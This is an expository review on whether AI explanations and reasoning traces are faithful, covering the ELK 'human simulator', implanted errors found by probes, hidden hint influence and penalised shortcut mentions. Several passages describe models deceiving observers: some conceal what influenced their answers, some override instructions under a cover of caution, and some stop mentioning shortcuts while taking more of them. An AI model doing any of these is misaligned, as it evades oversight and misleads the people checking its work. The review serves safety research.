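Training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation into human terms. For instance, if the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether it is on the pedestal. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

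| What happens | What people conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops a thief (training) | The diamond is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view (training) | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief takes it and clumsily covers the camera (training) | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture perfectly (later) | The diamond is there | No | **Yes** |

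Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so it isn't obvious which one training would find. Labelling errors favour the simulator. If something fooled people in 10 of 1,000 training cases, the simulator would match all 1,000 labels and the translator only 990.

Asking the reporter whether it is honest doesn't help. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* applies the argument to a language model that calculates what its questioner is most likely to believe. The model answers yes when someone asks whether it is now completely honest.

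### Proposed solutions and what came after

Christiano and colleagues want a training strategy that works even in the worst case, so they try to construct a counterexample to each proposal. One proposal is to collect better data by adding sensors or giving AI assistance to the people who supply the answers. The reporter might then learn to simulate a better-informed person, who could still miss a sufficiently sophisticated deception. Another proposal is to penalise complicated reporters, in the hope that honest translation is simpler than simulating a person. But translation may be more complicated if the predictor represents the world very differently from people.

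The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a proposal based on pairs of situations that look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. A reporter that simulates the human gives the same answers in both, so one could reward reporters whose answers depend on what happened. However, a reporter could earn this reward with answers that differ between the two situations but are still wrong.

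One objection to the whole argument is that the failure, though possible, may be unlikely. The two reporters can have identical training error without being equally probable, and someone deciding whether to use such a system would want to know the odds. By design, the worst-case method doesn't address this. A second objection is that the direct translator may be poorly defined. With enough freedom to interpret the predictor's numbers, one could find many translations that give the right answer to every training question but might give different answers about the perfect fake.

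EleutherAI's project page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that the usual way to find out what a model has learned is to ask it in some form. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues tested an alternative. They trained language models to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then fitted linear probes to the models' activations. The best probes recovered 89% of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to fit them. This is encouraging, but the researchers had implanted the errors and knew the right answers.

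Later work suggests that implanted behaviour may be unusually easy to detect. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools that describe a language model's activations. All three had helped to uncover implanted behaviour, but this test used behaviour that had arisen naturally. Another AI model read a transcript and predicted whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions.

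The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, one tool's output explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases. The tools could only read activations, so the result doesn't rule out methods that intervene inside the network.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this reasoning mentions what influenced the answer, researchers can ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the hint changes the model's answer to B, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

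*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned influential hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions, using six types of hint. The models mentioned influential hints at rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The average for hints that appealed to the user's opinion was 53.9%, so in nearly half the cases where such a hint changed the answer, the reasoning didn't mention it, as in the example of the doctor with two diagnoses.

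These rates depend on how researchers decide what counts as a mention. Three automatic methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases, so small differences between models mean little.

Users who see only the final answer learn even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that a keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their answers. It also cites a study in which probes showed that models settled on an answer early and then kept writing reasoning for show.

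Young cites another study in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An unmentioned helpful hint can mislead an expert too, because the expert may credit the model with solving a problem it would have failed without help. The problem remains in newer models. In *Beyond the Task*, GPT-6.1 Sol rarely stated the shortcut it used to find the right room.

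In hint tests, researchers have to infer that the hint mattered. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) instead inserts a reason directly into the model's reasoning trace. One such reason is that the model should avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. Others are extreme, such as a declared hatred of humans. The inserted text changed the outputs, and the models did not disclose its influence.

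A model's reasoning can also include the real cause of its decision and still mislead an observer who doesn't know its instructions. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), models were instructed to stay faithful to source texts but sometimes overrode them. In 65.1% of its reasoning on opposing sources, Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. This would look like responsible caution to a reader, who would need to know the original instruction to recognise that the model had replaced the task with a safety evaluation. GPT-4o most often failed by discussing the document's structure without mentioning the override.

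A correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning given for it is faithful, either. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent relationship between unfaithful reasoning and correctness across datasets and models. One of its measures of unfaithfulness did rise with the model's uncertainty about the final answer, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to look more closely at an explanation, even if the answer is right.

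### Training models to write what people can check

Developers can train a model to write reasoning that is easier to follow. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics problems with a *prover–verifier game*. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, judged whether they were correct. The prover had to write solutions that the verifier would accept, sometimes correct ones and sometimes wrong ones, and the verifier learned from both.

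As training continued, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. But the prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained just to get the right answer.

The game rewards solutions that a reader can check, whether or not they describe how the prover found the answer. The prover could reach an answer by a shortcut and then write a textbook derivation. This hardly matters for a school mathematics problem, since a valid derivation establishes the answer. It matters more when nobody can check the conclusion independently, or when the observer wants to predict what the prover will do next.

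A later training run at Google illustrates how training can make reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives the results for this small run, which was not part of any production model. References to shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Features of its solutions associated with shortcuts also became 26% more common.

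If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 126 at the end. The number it did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% figure measures how often the model used the relevant terms, so it greatly overstates any improvement in behaviour. Someone monitoring only those terms would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was growing.

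In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often. This supports the view that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### Tests of fidelity

Changing what an explanation cites and running the system again is a more reliable test of the explanation's fidelity than reading it more carefully. If someone removes the street fair from the traffic data and the planner still recommends the detour, the fair wasn't necessary for the decision. The test would expose the bug that treats the main road as closed on weekdays.

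Karvonen and colleagues automate such tests for language models. In one case, the model Gemma explained a piece of code containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random() × max) + min

Here random() gives a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and floor rounds down. Gemma's answer was that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but the function returns values from 2 to 11. One possible explanation was that the names "max" and "min" caused the error. Changing them to "a" and "b" reduced the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30, which is strong evidence for that explanation. A complete investigation like this takes 5 to 15 experiments and costs about one or two dollars.

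The same approach can expose other misleading explanations. Removing the doctor's opinion from the question tests whether the model was merely agreeing with it. Running the planner on a wet morning in the school holidays tests whether "the school run" is the right name for its feature. In each case, someone has to think of the relevant change, and the test shows only which inputs affect the behaviour, not how the network turns them into an answer.

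*Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations* (2026) tests whether a model relies on the sentences it cites. For example, one sentence in a story might state that Y is below and to the right of L, and another might say where D is. If asked where Y is relative to L, the model should cite only the first sentence. In the *sufficiency* test, the model sees only the cited sentence and scores 1 if its answer stays the same. In the *necessity* test, it sees the story without that sentence and scores 1 if it replies that it doesn't know. The faithfulness score is the average of the two. A model that repeats its answer in both tests scores 0.5, which suggests that it didn't need the sentence.

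When two causes are each sufficient, removing one at a time can wrongly suggest that neither matters. For example, if a fair and a burst pipe would each slow the main road to 25 minutes, the detour is still fastest after either one is removed. The *rubric landscape* review notes a similar limitation in a medical study that deleted single reasoning steps. A deleted step may have been unnecessary, or the remaining text may have contained the same information. Deleting the step together with any text that repeats its information would distinguish these possibilities.

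Having models report such causes themselves would be more convenient. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour, and their accuracy improved substantially, including on new types of prompt. But models trained on the same data to predict a different model's behaviour did just as well, so there was no evidence that self-prediction drew on special access to internal states.

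When models were trained to write full explanations, the explanations helped weaker AI predictors but misled stronger ones with specific, confident claims that were often wrong. If people respond similarly, these explanations could lead experts to abandon good predictions.

White lies are much easier to detect when the system has a readable task model, because a program can compare each statement in the explanation with that model and reject any that contradict it. This check can't catch errors in the model itself, and it isn't available for the diamond vault, because nobody can read what the predictor represents.

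A confidence threshold, like the one used for explanations built from an observer's concepts, can block claims based on too few samples, but it can't detect low fidelity.

The most practical remedy for omissions is to state them. The planner could report that the fair is slowing the main road, that its explanation omits nine smaller delays, and that its traffic data are from yesterday. The driver could then ask about the delays or doubt the data. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model should write a summary at the end of an explanatory conversation, so that people can check their understanding and share the result with others. Listing the omissions in that summary would let another expert question them too. But the system can list only omissions it can represent, so the list would not include a lane missing from the planner's map.
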